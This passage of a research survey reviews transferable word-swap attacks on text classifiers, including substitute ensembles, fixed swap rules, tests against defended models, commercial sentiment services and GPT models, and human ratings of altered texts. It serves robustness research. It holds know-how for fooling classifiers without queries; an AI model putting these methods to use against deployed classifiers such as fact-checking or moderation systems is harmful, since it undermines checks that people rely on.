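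To alter a new text, the attack applies the matching rules in descending order of salience until it reaches its edit limit, without querying any classifier. In one AG News story, the rules changed "Nortel Networks" to "Nortel Web" and "executives" to "administrators", and all 63 classifiers mislabelled the result.

The study compares each word's link to a label before and after the swap, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

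PMI(w, z) = p(w, z) / (p(w) · p(z)).

This is how often the word and the label occur together, divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. The usual definition takes the logarithm of this ratio. If half of all reviews are positive and 80% of a word's occurrences are in positive reviews, the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The table shows some of the rules from MR.

| True label | Swap | Link to the true label | Link to the other label |
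|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | brilliant → brainy | falls | rises |
| Positive | web → network | falls | rises |
| Positive | average → mediocre | falls | rises |
| Negative | toilet → bathroom | falls | rises |
| Negative | excruciating → harrowing | falls | rises |

Only the direction of these changes is safe to use, because some printed values are above 6, but the printed formula cannot give more than 2 when there are two equally common labels.

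"Web" and "toilet" look like accidents of the dataset, since neither word indicates much about the quality of a film. But "mediocre" is harsher than "average", and "harrowing" can be praise for a war film, while "excruciating" rarely is. PMI cannot distinguish an accidental association from a real difference in meaning, so some of the rules may transfer because the classifiers have correctly learned what the words mean.

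#### Rules from models and rules from counts

Yuan and colleagues also made rules without any neural network, using the same salience formula but replacing the ensemble's scores with the PMI values of the two words. The next table compares the success rates of both kinds of rule with those of two attacks that query the target. Every attack could change up to 30% of the words.

| Dataset and target | HAWR rules | PMI rules | PWWS | Genetic attack |
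|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, all 63 models | 69.0% | 39.6% | 69.1% | 82.4% |
| AG News, BERT | 33.0% | 19.7% | 33.2% | 65.5% |
| MR, all 63 models | 87.7% | 79.0% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| MR, BERT | 58.3% | 45.1% | 78.5% | 92.8% |

On AG News, PWWS needed about 176 queries per text to match HAWR, which used a fixed list of word swaps and no queries. Against an LSTM, HAWR beat PWWS by 75.9% to 64.1%. A fixed list can work this well only if many classifiers respond to the same words in similar ways.

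The 63 models include the six that supplied the rules, but this overlap can't explain much of the result. Even if the rules had fooled those six on every text, the average for the other 57 would still be about 66%.

Changes chosen using only counts of words and labels fool the classifiers on 39.6% of AG News texts and 79.0% of MR reviews. This supports the idea of shared associations, but there is no comparison with random synonyms. Changing up to 30% of the words at random would also cause some errors, and only the errors beyond those are due to the counts.

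The 29-point gap between the two kinds of rule on AG News suggests that the classifiers also share weaknesses that simple counts don't capture. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap to the ensemble's scores, which reflect both how neural networks behave and the contexts in which the words appear. But PMI is a crude statistic, and a better one might close some of the gap. A word that occurs once, in a positive review, gets the same maximum ratio as one that occurs fifty times in positive reviews and never in negative ones. A simple linear classifier trained on word counts would make a fairer comparison, because it would give less weight to such rare words.

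Both kinds of rule work less well against BERT. This would make sense if BERT relies partly on what it learned about words in pretraining, and so depends less on chance patterns in one dataset.

Yuan and colleagues ran the clearest test of the rules on unseen classifiers, using a different task: deciding whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is unrelated to another. They derived new rules from six models and tested them on three others that were not used in the search.

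| Target | HAWR rules, no queries | TextFooler, about 24 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 72.4% | 72.9% |
| DecompAtt | 73.8% | 75.8% |
| XLNet | 68.4% | 67.7% |

XLNet is a large pre-trained model, so the rules do not work only on small networks trained from scratch.

*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports similar regularities in a search for trigger phrases that work on any input. Phrases found using an LSTM trained on film-review sentences also lowered BERT's accuracy by 14% to 51%, and lowered the accuracy of another LSTM, trained on IMDB, by 18% to 34%. A phrase that works on many texts cannot depend on the exact wording of one of them. The IMDB result also suggests that some associations are common to film reviews in general rather than specific to one training set.

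Tramèr and colleagues found that an attack on malware classifiers can also rely on statistics alone. They moved each app's features towards the average of the other class, without consulting any model. This changed fewer than ten of 1,000 yes-or-no features on average, but it lowered accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear classifier and 72% for a neural network. The features are a little like a list of which words a text contains, so the result resembles the one for PMI rules.

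### Distance past the boundary

An attack that stops as soon as the label changes may leave the text barely past the substitute model's decision boundary, so a slightly different classifier may still label the text correctly.

Suppose the substitute and the target both start with log-odds of 3 for the true label, a probability of about 95%. The attack picks swaps that work well on the substitute, so assume the target's log-odds fall only half as far as the substitute's. The table shows two points at which the attack could stop.

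| Stopping point | Substitute's log-odds | Substitute's probability | Target's log-odds | Target's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First success | −0.1 | 48% | 1.45 | 81% |
| Later | −3.2 | 4% | −0.1 | 48% |

When the attack first fools the substitute, it is only halfway to fooling the target. It has to continue until the substitute is almost certain of the wrong label.

Image experiments support this. Liu, Chen and colleagues could fool each classifier with very small changes to an image, but the altered images transferred well only when the changes were larger. On the map of the anemone fish, VGG-16 had a small hole of wrong answers inside the region it otherwise labelled correctly. An attack on VGG-16 can stop in that hole, but the resulting image doesn't fool the other four classifiers, which have no hole there.

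The evidence from text is less direct. Continued editing may explain part of SEP-Attack's lead over Kwon and Lee's method, but none of the text experiments isolates the effect of when the attack stops. Doing so would require running one attack on one substitute, stopping it at several levels of confidence in the wrong label, and reporting the number of changed words at each level.

*Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) describes an attack that includes a step to reduce the number of changes. When the researchers tested texts altered to fool BERT on a CNN, and vice versa, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, the best result among the attacks they compared. This suggests that transfer does not require many edits. It gives little evidence about whether transfer depends on distance past the decision boundary, because a text with few changes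 is not necessarily close to the boundary. Restoring a word that had little effect makes the text more like the original but barely changes the classifier's confidence.

#### Flat regions

Altered texts may also transfer better from flat regions of the loss, where a small change in wording barely changes the substitute models' scores. SEP-Attack selects candidates on this assumption.

Yao and colleagues cite one theoretical result that links flatness to better transfer and another that suggests flatness alone is not enough. Both results are about adversarial transfer in general. Text is made of discrete words, so it has no continuous neighborhood in which to measure flatness.

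In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, selecting candidates for flatness raised SEP-Attack's success rate by at most 0.4 points.

This is weak evidence for flatness but not strong evidence against it, because the attack tests only one neighbour for each short candidate, which gives a very rough estimate.

The selection also had little room to do better than a random choice. The attack chooses ten of at most 40 candidates and succeeds if any one of them fools the target. If ten of the 40 would fool it, ten chosen at random would include at least one of them 96% of the time. If only two would, the chance falls to 44%, and a good ranking could help much more. Submitting every candidate to the target would show how many successes the selection misses.

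Even a larger gain would not have been conclusive, because the test does not distinguish flatness from distance past the boundary. Each neighbour replaces a swapped-in word with one closer to the original, which partly undoes the attack. A text far past the boundary can stay misclassified after this change even if its score rises steeply.

### Why averaging several models helps

The three explanations also suggest why attacking several substitutes at once helps. With only one substitute, the attacker cannot tell whether other models share a weakness or whether it is specific to that substitute.

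This example uses an invented review, "This clever little film kept me smiling", and two substitutes, A and B. The numbers below are log-odds for "positive", so a negative number means the model has switched to "negative".

| Edit | A | B | Average of A and B | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| film → picture | −1.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| clever → crafty | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

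An attack on A alone chooses "picture" because it lowers A's log-odds the most. But that word affects only A, so the target still labels the review positive. An attack on the average chooses "crafty", which makes all three models mislabel the review.

Averaging can't filter out every quirk of a single model. If "picture" lowered A's log-odds by 6 instead of 3.5, A would be at −4.0 and the average at −1.0, so the attack would choose "picture". With more substitute models, each has less effect on the average, so a single model's quirk must be larger to change the choice. Averaging probabilities instead of log-odds also helps in this example. The average probability of "positive" would be 45% after "picture" and 38% after "crafty", so the attack would still choose "crafty".

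If B were an exact copy of A, the average would equal A's own score for every edit, and the attack would make the same choices as with A alone. Substitutes that are merely similar help a little. Suppose that each model's response to an edit is a shared effect plus a quirk. If the quirks have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two models, the variance of the average quirk of N models is

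σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

Four models with unrelated quirks reduce the variance to 25% of its original value. If their quirks have a correlation of 0.8, four models reduce it only to 85%, and adding more models cannot bring it below 80%. A group of similar substitutes can still be useful if the target belongs to the same family, because the target then probably shares their quirks. In that case, adding a very different model could make the attack reject an edit that would have worked.

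Liu, Chen and colleagues measured the benefit of using several substitutes by altering 100 images using either one substitute or the four classifiers other than the target. The table gives the target's accuracy on the altered images, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

| Target | One substitute (range over four) | All four substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 19–39% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 13–38% | 1% |
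| ResNet-50 | 17–34% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 19–21% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 5–18% | 5% |

The images made with four substitutes also had smaller changes, so larger changes cannot explain the improvement. The ensemble worked best against the three ResNets, and for each of them it included two closely related models. Against GoogLeNet, it did no better than the best single substitute, though an attacker would not have known in advance which substitute was best.

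In some of their tests on text classifiers, Yuan and colleagues found that altered texts made on an ensemble had a higher average transfer rate than those made on a second copy of the target. The copy has a different random start, so an attack on it can exploit quirks that the target lacks. An ensemble filters out many of these quirks, even if none of its members is as similar to the target as the copy is.

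The ensembles their search found for AG News also fit this account. PWWS texts depend heavily on the choice of substitute, and the six-model ensemble for PWWS combined RoBERTa with LSTMs and CNNs that use four different kinds of word embedding. The choice of substitute matters little for the genetic attack, and four of the six models in its ensemble used the same kind of embedding, ELMo.

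## Tests on defended classifiers, commercial services and large language models

Most targets so far are undefended classifiers that researchers trained themselves. Researchers have also attacked classifiers built to resist altered texts, commercial services whose workings only the company knows, and large language models that label texts by following a written instruction.

### Adversarial training

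Adversarial training, as used for InCrediblAE's RoBERTa target, adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training data. Li and colleagues used CLARE to alter the AG News training texts, trained new classifiers on both the original and altered texts, and then attacked those classifiers with CLARE. They did this for BERT and a CNN, with all the training data and with a tenth of it.

| Classifier | Training data | Success before | Success after | Words changed before | Words changed after |
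|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | all | 79.1% | 61.1% | 6.1% | 11.2% |
| CNN | all | 92.7% | 82.4% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| BERT | a tenth | 96.1% | 83.8% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| CNN | a tenth | 99.0% | 95.5% | 5.6% | 5.9% |

CLARE's success rate against the fully trained BERT fell by 18.0 points, and the attack had to change almost twice as many words. Accuracy on unaltered news stories fell by only 0.2 points. The test was demanding because CLARE could query the retrained classifier to find new weaknesses. In preliminary tests, other attacks were less effective than CLARE against the retrained classifiers.

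More ordinary training data helped BERT about as much as adversarial training did. With no altered texts in the training data, CLARE's success rate was 96.1% against the BERT trained on a tenth of the data and 79.1% against the one trained on all of it, a difference of 17.0 points. Some of the benefit of adversarial training may come from having more examples, not from the attack's choice of words. Training with the same number of harmlessly reworded stories instead would show how much.

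Ahmed and colleagues adversarially trained five models on Bangla texts, using three sets of altered texts. Afterwards, TextFooler still succeeded on 32.1% of texts on average and BAE on 54.2%. They have not yet published matching results for the undefended models, so it is unclear how much the training helped. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of altered texts. BAE's success rate ranged across the models from 40.2% against MuRIL, a model for Indian languages in general, to 64.2% against BanglishBERT, but only from 51.7% to 56.2% across the three training sets.

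### SHIELD

An attack that queries its target normally assumes that the target scores every version of a text in the same way. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *SHIELD*, describe a defence that breaks this assumption. It replaces the last layer of a trained classifier with several small "heads", five in their experiments, and mixes the heads' scores differently for each text:

ŷ = (1/K) · Σⱼ αⱼ wⱼ ỹⱼ.

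K is the number of heads and ỹⱼ is the set of scores from head j. The weight wⱼ depends on the text, and αⱼ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the weights and on random noise. With suitable settings, one head gets nearly all the weight. Training also pushes the heads to rely on different words.

Suppose one head handles the invented review "This clever little film kept me smiling" and gives "positive" a probability of 0.94. When the attacker deletes "clever", a second head handles the text and gives 0.96, so "clever" seems not to matter. When the attacker deletes "film" instead, a third head gives 0.80, so "film" seems important and the attacker starts with the wrong word. Submitting the same text again doesn't help much, because the same head usually handles it.

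Le and colleagues ran 14 attacks on four kinds of classifier and three datasets. Accuracy under attack was at least as high with SHIELD as without it in 154 of the 168 combinations. The table gives some of the results for short film reviews.

| Attack | BERT | BERT with SHIELD | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 8% | 26% | 5% | 39% |
| PWWS | 14% | 35% | 15% | 45% |
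| BAE | 38% | 46% | 43% | 57% |
| BERT-Attack | 4% | 17% | 3% | 23% |
| Particle swarm | 14% | 12% | 7% | 15% |
| CLARE | 23% | 28% | 27% | 54% |

The improvement is large in relative terms, but the defended BERT still mislabels more than half of the reviews under each of these attacks. SHIELD worked much better on clickbait headlines, where BERT's accuracy under CLARE rose from 48% to 86%.

Le and colleagues also compared SHIELD with a form of adversarial training under three attacks (TextFooler, PWWS and a character-level attack) on all three datasets. BERT's average accuracy was 31% without a defence, 45% with adversarial training and 58% with SHIELD. The comparison may favour SHIELD, because Le and colleagues tuned one of its settings against two of the three attacks.

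### A transfer attack on both defences

Le and colleagues say they designed SHIELD mainly to defend against direct attacks, not transfer attacks, so it probably hinders SEP-Attack less than it hinders query-based attacks.

Liu and colleagues tested SEP-Attack on two defended BERT classifiers, one with SHIELD and one with adversarial training. The training used texts altered by HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose which letters or words to change. The table compares the results with those for the undefended BERT. BBA uses the target's probabilities, while LeapAttack and HQA-Attack use only its labels. The limits were again 100 queries or ten submissions per text.

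| Attack | AG News, no defence | AG News, HotFlip training | AG News, SHIELD | IMDB, no defence | IMDB, HotFlip training | IMDB, SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 18.8% | 16.0% | 19.8% | 7.1% | 7.6% | 4.1% |
| BBA | 40.5% | 30.0% | 39.2% | 45.4% | 45.2% | 37.8% |
| LeapAttack | 30.4% | 27.6% | 28.2% | 26.1% | 23.2% | 19.0% |
| HQA-Attack | 33.0% | 29.1% | 41.6% | 27.8% | 24.3% | 24.4% |
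| Kwon and Lee's ensemble | 12.7% | 14.4% | 7.5% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 30.5% |
| SEP-Attack | 58.8% | 33.3% | 47.1% | 99.1% | 85.4% | 97.9% |

On IMDB, the results fit the expectation. SHIELD lowered SEP-Attack's success by only 1.2 points, but BBA's and LeapAttack's by about seven. But on AG News, it lowered SEP-Attack's success by 11.7 points and hardly affected most of the query-based attacks. The limit of 100 queries may partly explain the weak effect on query-based attacks, since Le and colleagues found that SHIELD's advantage grows as attackers get more queries.

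HotFlip training hindered SEP-Attack more than SHIELD did on both datasets. On AG News it cut SEP-Attack's success rate by 25.5 points, compared with 10.5 for BBA and less than four for the other query-based attacks in the comparison. An attack that queries the retrained classifier can adapt to it, whereas SEP-Attack's examples are still built using substitutes without adversarial training. Adversarial training may also move the target's decision boundary away from the substitutes', as Tramèr and colleagues found in image experiments. Training the substitutes the same way might recover some of the loss, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

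SEP-Attack's lead over the best query-based attack in the table shrank to 3.3 points on AG News after HotFlip training. That is a difference of about 15 texts, too few to be sure which attack is better against this classifier. On IMDB, its lead stayed at 40 points or more with either defence. The attack can change many more words in a long review, which may be enough to overcome a moderate shift in the classifier's boundary.

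SHIELD also seems to have lowered accuracy in these tests. BERT with SHIELD labelled 88.0% of unaltered AG News texts correctly, compared with 93.0% for the ordinary BERT and 91.6% after HotFlip training. Multiplying accuracy by the share of texts that survive SEP-Attack gives the share of AG News texts labelled correctly under attack, which is about 38% for the ordinary BERT, 47% with SHIELD and 61% after HotFlip training.

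### Certified defences

Adversarial training and SHIELD make attacks harder, but only a certified defence such as *S-GBT* aims to rule them out. Its guarantee covers every text made by keeping each word or replacing it with one of its nearest neighbours among word vectors. It does not cover synonyms outside those neighbours, or CLARE's insertions and merges.

*CluCERT* (2025) applies certification to large language models. It generates 1,000 versions of each text by swapping words and calculates a "certified radius", which is how much the text can change without changing the model's answer. The guarantee is statistical, with a 5% allowance for error, because it relies on a sample of versions. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of texts whose certified radius is at least that large.

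### Commercial services

Liu and colleagues tested their attack on the sentiment services of Alibaba Cloud and Google Cloud, using 100 Yelp reviews and the same limits on queries and submissions. TextBugger, a query-based attack, introduces spelling errors.

| Attack | Alibaba | Google |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 56.5% | 17.5% |
| BBA | 58.7% | 30.9% |
| LeapAttack | 59.8% | 29.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 55.4% | 37.1% |
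| Kwon and Lee's ensemble | 18.6% | 16.5% |
| HAWR | 9.8% | 18.6% |
| SEP-Attack | 64.1% | 75.3% |

With so few reviews, each rate has a margin of error of up to ten points either way. SEP-Attack's 38-point lead over HQA-Attack on Google is far too large to be chance, but its 4.3-point lead over LeapAttack on Alibaba could be. Nearly all the percentages fit a total of 92 correctly labelled reviews for Alibaba and 97 for Google, so SEP-Attack probably fooled Alibaba on 59 reviews and LeapAttack on 55. Even if SEP-Attack succeeded on all of LeapAttack's 55 and four more, the difference would be weak evidence, because when two equally good attacks differ on four reviews, one of them wins all four one time in eight.

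The attacks transferred less well to the services than to BERT in the laboratory, where SEP-Attack fooled BERT on 93.0% of Yelp reviews and HAWR fooled it on 42.7%. One plausible reason is that the substitutes had learned from Yelp reviews like those used to test BERT, whereas the services may have learned from quite different texts. If so, the overlap in training data inflates the usual laboratory results, as it appeared to in the image experiments of Jalwana and colleagues.

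The query-based attacks did much worse on Google than on Alibaba, while SEP-Attack did somewhat better on Google. Black-box tests cannot show why, because when an altered text fails, the classifier may be robust to the change or an earlier step may have undone it. For example, a service may correct spelling or otherwise clean up a text before classifying it, which could be why TextBugger's typing errors so rarely worked on Google. But LeapAttack swaps correctly spelled words, and its success rate was also half as high on Google, so spelling correction cannot fully explain the difference.

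A company can replace the model behind a service without telling anyone. If it does, a second test of the service measures a different classifier, and a change in the success rate could come from the attack, the model or the preprocessing. *Robustness Over Time* (2023) addresses this by running altered texts through successive dated versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and, in a later revision, GPT-4o. Researchers can do that only when the company keeps old versions available.

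### AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++

A fixed set of altered texts lets researchers compare many models on the same material. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built such a set, AdvGLUE, from five language tasks. One is classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and the others involve judging pairs of texts, for instance whether two questions mean the same thing. They ran five word-level attacks, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack and the particle swarm, against BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They kept an altered text only if it fooled all three and changed at most 15% of the words. These two conditions eliminated about 60% to 80% of the texts, and human annotators then removed many more.

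The table gives the average accuracy of six other classifiers across the tasks, on altered texts from three of the attacks. The BERT and RoBERTa models here were trained separately from the ones the attacks used. The last column is the average score on the unaltered tasks.

| Classifier | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Particle swarm | Unaltered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.0% | 45.2% | 45.9% | 85.8 |
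| ELECTRA | 43.1% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 93.2 |
| RoBERTa | 56.5% | 60.5% | 49.8% | 91.4 |
| T5 | 60.0% | 64.6% | 59.8% | 90.4 |
| DeBERTa | 65.1% | 68.0% | 65.3% | 92.7 |
| ALBERT | 66.7% | 73.5% | 70.4% | 91.9 |

All six models do much worse on the altered texts, including four with architectures that none of the attacked models used. A text that already fools three models is more likely than most to fool a fourth, so the results measure how well the most transferable texts work. They don't measure how often an attack produces such texts, as an ordinary transfer rate would.

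ELECTRA averages 41.7 over the whole of AdvGLUE and RoBERTa averages 50.2, although the attacks used RoBERTa and not ELECTRA. Wang, Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of transfer between architectures. But the gap comes from two tasks about whether one text follows from another. On sentiment the two models are nearly equal, at 58.6% and 58.5%, so the gap may reflect ELECTRA's handling of those two tasks more than transfer in general.

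They also tested classifiers trained with three other robust training methods, SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT, which disturb the word vectors instead of adding altered texts. SMART raised RoBERTa's accuracy on all five kinds of word-level attack, by 13 points for the particle swarm attack and by less than one for spelling errors. It helped BERT only against TextFooler's texts. FreeLB left RoBERTa's overall score almost unchanged, and InfoBERT lowered it by about four points.

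*DecodingTrust* (2023) extended the idea to large language models. Its altered texts, called AdvGLUE++, were made by attacking three openly available models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. On the texts made with Alpaca, GPT-4 averaged 55.6% accuracy, 32 points lower than on unaltered texts, and GPT-3.5 averaged 49.2%, a drop of 30 points. An attacker can therefore use a small language model as a substitute for a much larger one when creating altered texts.

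### Large language models as classifiers

Liu and colleagues used even smaller substitutes. They generated the altered texts for Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, all from 2023 or 2024, with the same ensemble they had used against BERT. The table includes BERT for comparison. The columns for accuracy under attack are approximate because they combine the original accuracy with the success rate.

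| Target | AG News, accuracy | AG News, success | AG News, accuracy under attack | Yelp, accuracy | Yelp, success | Yelp, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.0% | 58.8% | 38% | 97.1% | 93.0% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6% | 38.7% | 50% | 94.2% | 65.0% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.0% | 41.6% | 44% | 93.6% | 72.9% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.4% | 32.3% | 56% | 95.0% | 64.4% | 34% |

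The language models resist SEP-Attack better than BERT, even though they start from a lower accuracy. The other two transfer attacks, HAWR and Kwon and Lee's ensemble, succeeded on at most 22.3% of texts against any of the three models. Some of the apparent robustness on AG News may arise because the success rate excludes stories mislabeled before any attack, which for Mistral are a quarter of the total. If the excluded stories are mostly borderline cases, such as business news about technology companies, the remaining stories are the hardest to flip.

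A language model's original accuracy depends on the prompt, so the attack's success rate does too. Suppose a model labels 750 of 1,000 stories correctly and an attack flips 300 of them, a success rate of 40%. With a prompt that describes the topics more clearly, the model labels another 100 borderline stories correctly, and the attack flips 80 of those. The success rate rises to 380/850, or 45%. Judged by that rate alone, the clearer prompt looks worse, but the model now labels 470 stories correctly under attack instead of 450.

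In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) used synonym swaps to attack GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the newest models in these tests. They used two datasets: Emotion, which sorts Twitter messages into six emotions, and SST-5, which grades film reviews from very negative to very positive. They altered the texts using a small substitute model trained on the target's labels for 50 texts, then submitted either one or five altered versions of each text to the target. They repeated the one-version test with two defences. One adds a warning about altered texts to the prompt, and the other has GPT-4o paraphrase each text before classification.

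| Target and dataset | One version | Five versions | One version, with warning | One version, with paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Emotion | 40.8% | 63.7% | 34.0% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4.1, Emotion | 50.3% | 75.2% | 45.6% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o, SST-5 | 32.0% | 56.1% | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4.1, SST-5 | 50.8% | 80.7% | 46.6% | 44.3% |

These rates are not comparable with those for Llama or GPT-3.5. Here the attack succeeds whenever the model's answer changes, whether or not the first answer was right. On SST-5, a change from "positive" to "very positive" counts as a success, even though a single mild synonym could justify the new label. With two labels, many of these changes would not be errors.

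The results give a rare measurement of how much several tries overlap. If five versions each had an independent 40.8% chance of changing GPT-4o's answer on Emotion, at least one would succeed on 93% of the texts, but the actual figure is 63.7%. Either the versions mostly succeed and fail on the same texts, or the later ones are weaker than the first.

Paraphrasing helped more than the warning in all four cases, and on Emotion it nearly halved the attack's success against GPT-4o. A paraphrase probably replaces some of the odd synonyms with ordinary words. It can also change the label by itself, which would count as a success for the attack, so the defence may work better than it appears to. Paraphrasing needs no change to the classifier, so a commercial service could add it without outside testers knowing.

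In these tests GPT-4.1 was easier to fool than GPT-4o, although it is the newer model. Of two query-based attacks, one also succeeded more often against GPT-4.1 and the other less often. The rows for two other attacks, HQA-Attack and LeapAttack, are unreliable. Each has exactly the same success rate, similarity and number of queries against GPT-4.1 on both datasets, which looks like a copying error.

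Wang, Liang and colleagues also replaced their small substitute with Claude, a large language model from Anthropic. This lowered the success rate by about 23 percentage points on average, to around 20%. Claude was thus a worse stand-in for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than a small network trained on those models' answers. This agrees with the results of He and colleagues, whose substitutes also learned from the target's outputs.

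The newest model in published word-swap tests seems to be GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* also lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 as targets, but its result tables cover only two GPT models. *CluCERT*, from December 2025, still used GPT-3.5 in some tests. None of these experiments compares several sizes of one model under the same attack and prompt, so they don't show whether larger language models are harder to fool.

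## What human readers make of the altered texts

An altered text exposes a classifier's mistake only if the original label is still correct. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes a film review that TextFooler altered to fool BERT. The original praises "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", and the altered version describes "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, and many readers would also call the altered version negative. The change still counts as an error by BERT in the attack's success rate.

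If an attack changes a classifier's answer on 80 of 100 texts, and the new label is correct for 20 of those 80 altered texts, the attack has found only 60 errors.

Jin and colleagues, who introduced TextFooler, said that it preserves the meaning, the grammar and the label that people would give. An attack can preserve one of these without the others. For example, changing the city in a football report changes its meaning, but readers would still label it as sport. Studies with human readers report very different figures partly because some asked readers about meaning and others asked about labels.

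### InCrediblAE's ratings

For the InCrediblAE competition, Przybyła and colleagues randomly selected 100 successful texts from each of the six entries. All were from the fact-checking task and targeted the adversarially trained RoBERTa classifier. One member of a competing team and one organiser compared each altered text with its original and decided whether it kept the meaning, changed it or made no sense. A third annotator settled disagreements. The first two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

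The table shows these ratings next to the automatic BODEGA scores for the same task and target. The last column is each entry's success rate multiplied by the share of its rated texts that kept their meaning.

| Entry | BODEGA score | Meaning preserved | Fooled the classifier and kept the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | 0.82 | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | 0.80 | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | 0.71 | 62% | 62% |
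| Palöri | 0.66 | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.51 | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.44 | 99% | 50% |

The human ranking is almost the reverse of the automatic one. SINAI fooled the classifier on only half of the texts, but it replaces letters with look-alike characters, so people still read the same words. It produced several times as many texts that both fooled the classifier and kept their meaning as OpenFact or TextTrojaners did. The difference between OpenFact and TextTrojaners is too small to matter with 100 texts each.

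Fact-checking is an unusually strict test of whether an altered text keeps its meaning. Each text pairs a claim with evidence, and the label records whether the evidence supports the claim, so changing one name or date can reverse the label. Under the instructions, annotators also had to count a changed name, year or place as a change of meaning. Przybyła and colleagues chose this task because small edits matter so much in it, so the ratings may not hold for the other four tasks.

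Lewoniewski and colleagues, the OpenFact team, checked some of their own altered texts and found a similar result. About half of the edits added false information, such as changing "Teck was a professional athlete" to "Teck was a professional maid". About a quarter reversed a statement, such as changing "Grease did not have a soundtrack" to "Grease did include a soundtrack". Only about 15% fully preserved the meaning.

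They reply that these figures describe single edits, whereas their texts average six sentences. If one sentence in six changes, most of the message remains. They also say that BLEURT, the network that computes the semantic part of the BODEGA score, rates long texts sentence by sentence and averages the results. If five unchanged sentences score 1.0 and the sixth scores 0.4, the average is still 0.9.

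The reply is reasonable for a long news article, where the label depends on the style of the whole article. It is much weaker for fact-checking, the only task that people rated, because the altered sentence may be the claim itself. The average of six sentences also covers all five tasks, including those with long articles.

### CLARE on news topics and on reviews

OpenFact's fact-checking texts came from CLARE, which did well in its own human study. Li and colleagues took 300 AG News stories that both CLARE and TextFooler had altered successfully, and had five crowd workers choose a topic for each version. The workers chose the original topic 68.0% of the time for CLARE's texts and 70.1% for TextFooler's. They chose it only 71% of the time for unaltered stories, because topics such as business and technology overlap.

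An attack can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. In one baseball report, CLARE changed "LOS ANGELES" to "Milwaukee NEXT", and the classifier switched its label from sport to world news. An InCrediblAE annotator would have to say that the meaning had changed, but a reader asked for the topic would still choose sport, so the classifier was wrong. Li and colleagues also asked judges which attack's text was closer in meaning to the original. The judges preferred CLARE's in 56.1% of responses and TextFooler's in 15.8%, but they had been told to ignore differences in names and numbers, the changes that matter most in fact-checking.

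The topic test is rather insensitive because agreement was only 71% even on unaltered stories. If 5% of CLARE's stories had really changed topic, and judges had chosen the old topic for a tenth of those, agreement would have fallen by about three points, to the observed 68%. The result is also compatible with no changed topics, since CLARE's figure has a margin of error of 2.4 points.

CLARE does much worse on sentiment. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Nine attacks had altered the reviews to fool DistilBERT. Participants saw each text alone, labelled it positive or negative, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. The table gives the results for six of the attacks.

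| Texts | Source of new words | Given the original label | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| Particle swarm | sememes | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% |

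Across all nine attacks, participants gave 71.9% of the altered texts their original label. With two labels, 55.4% is little better than guessing. The words that masked language models propose can reverse a review's judgement. Li and colleagues print a restaurant review that originally said a new server "did not impact our service at all". CLARE changed "impact" to "enhance", which turns the reassurance into a complaint. Counter-fitting pushes the vectors of antonyms apart, which probably explains why TextFooler's texts kept their original labels much more often, even though they sounded odd.

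BAE and CLARE also aroused the least suspicion of the six attacks. An attack that chooses words for how well they fit may produce more fluent text that is less likely to keep its original label.

For each attack, the survey included about the same number of texts at every level of editing, up to 40% of the words, so heavily altered texts were probably more common than in ordinary use. But Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of changed words and whether people gave the original label, perhaps because one badly chosen word can be enough to change the sentiment.

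### How many swaps keep the meaning

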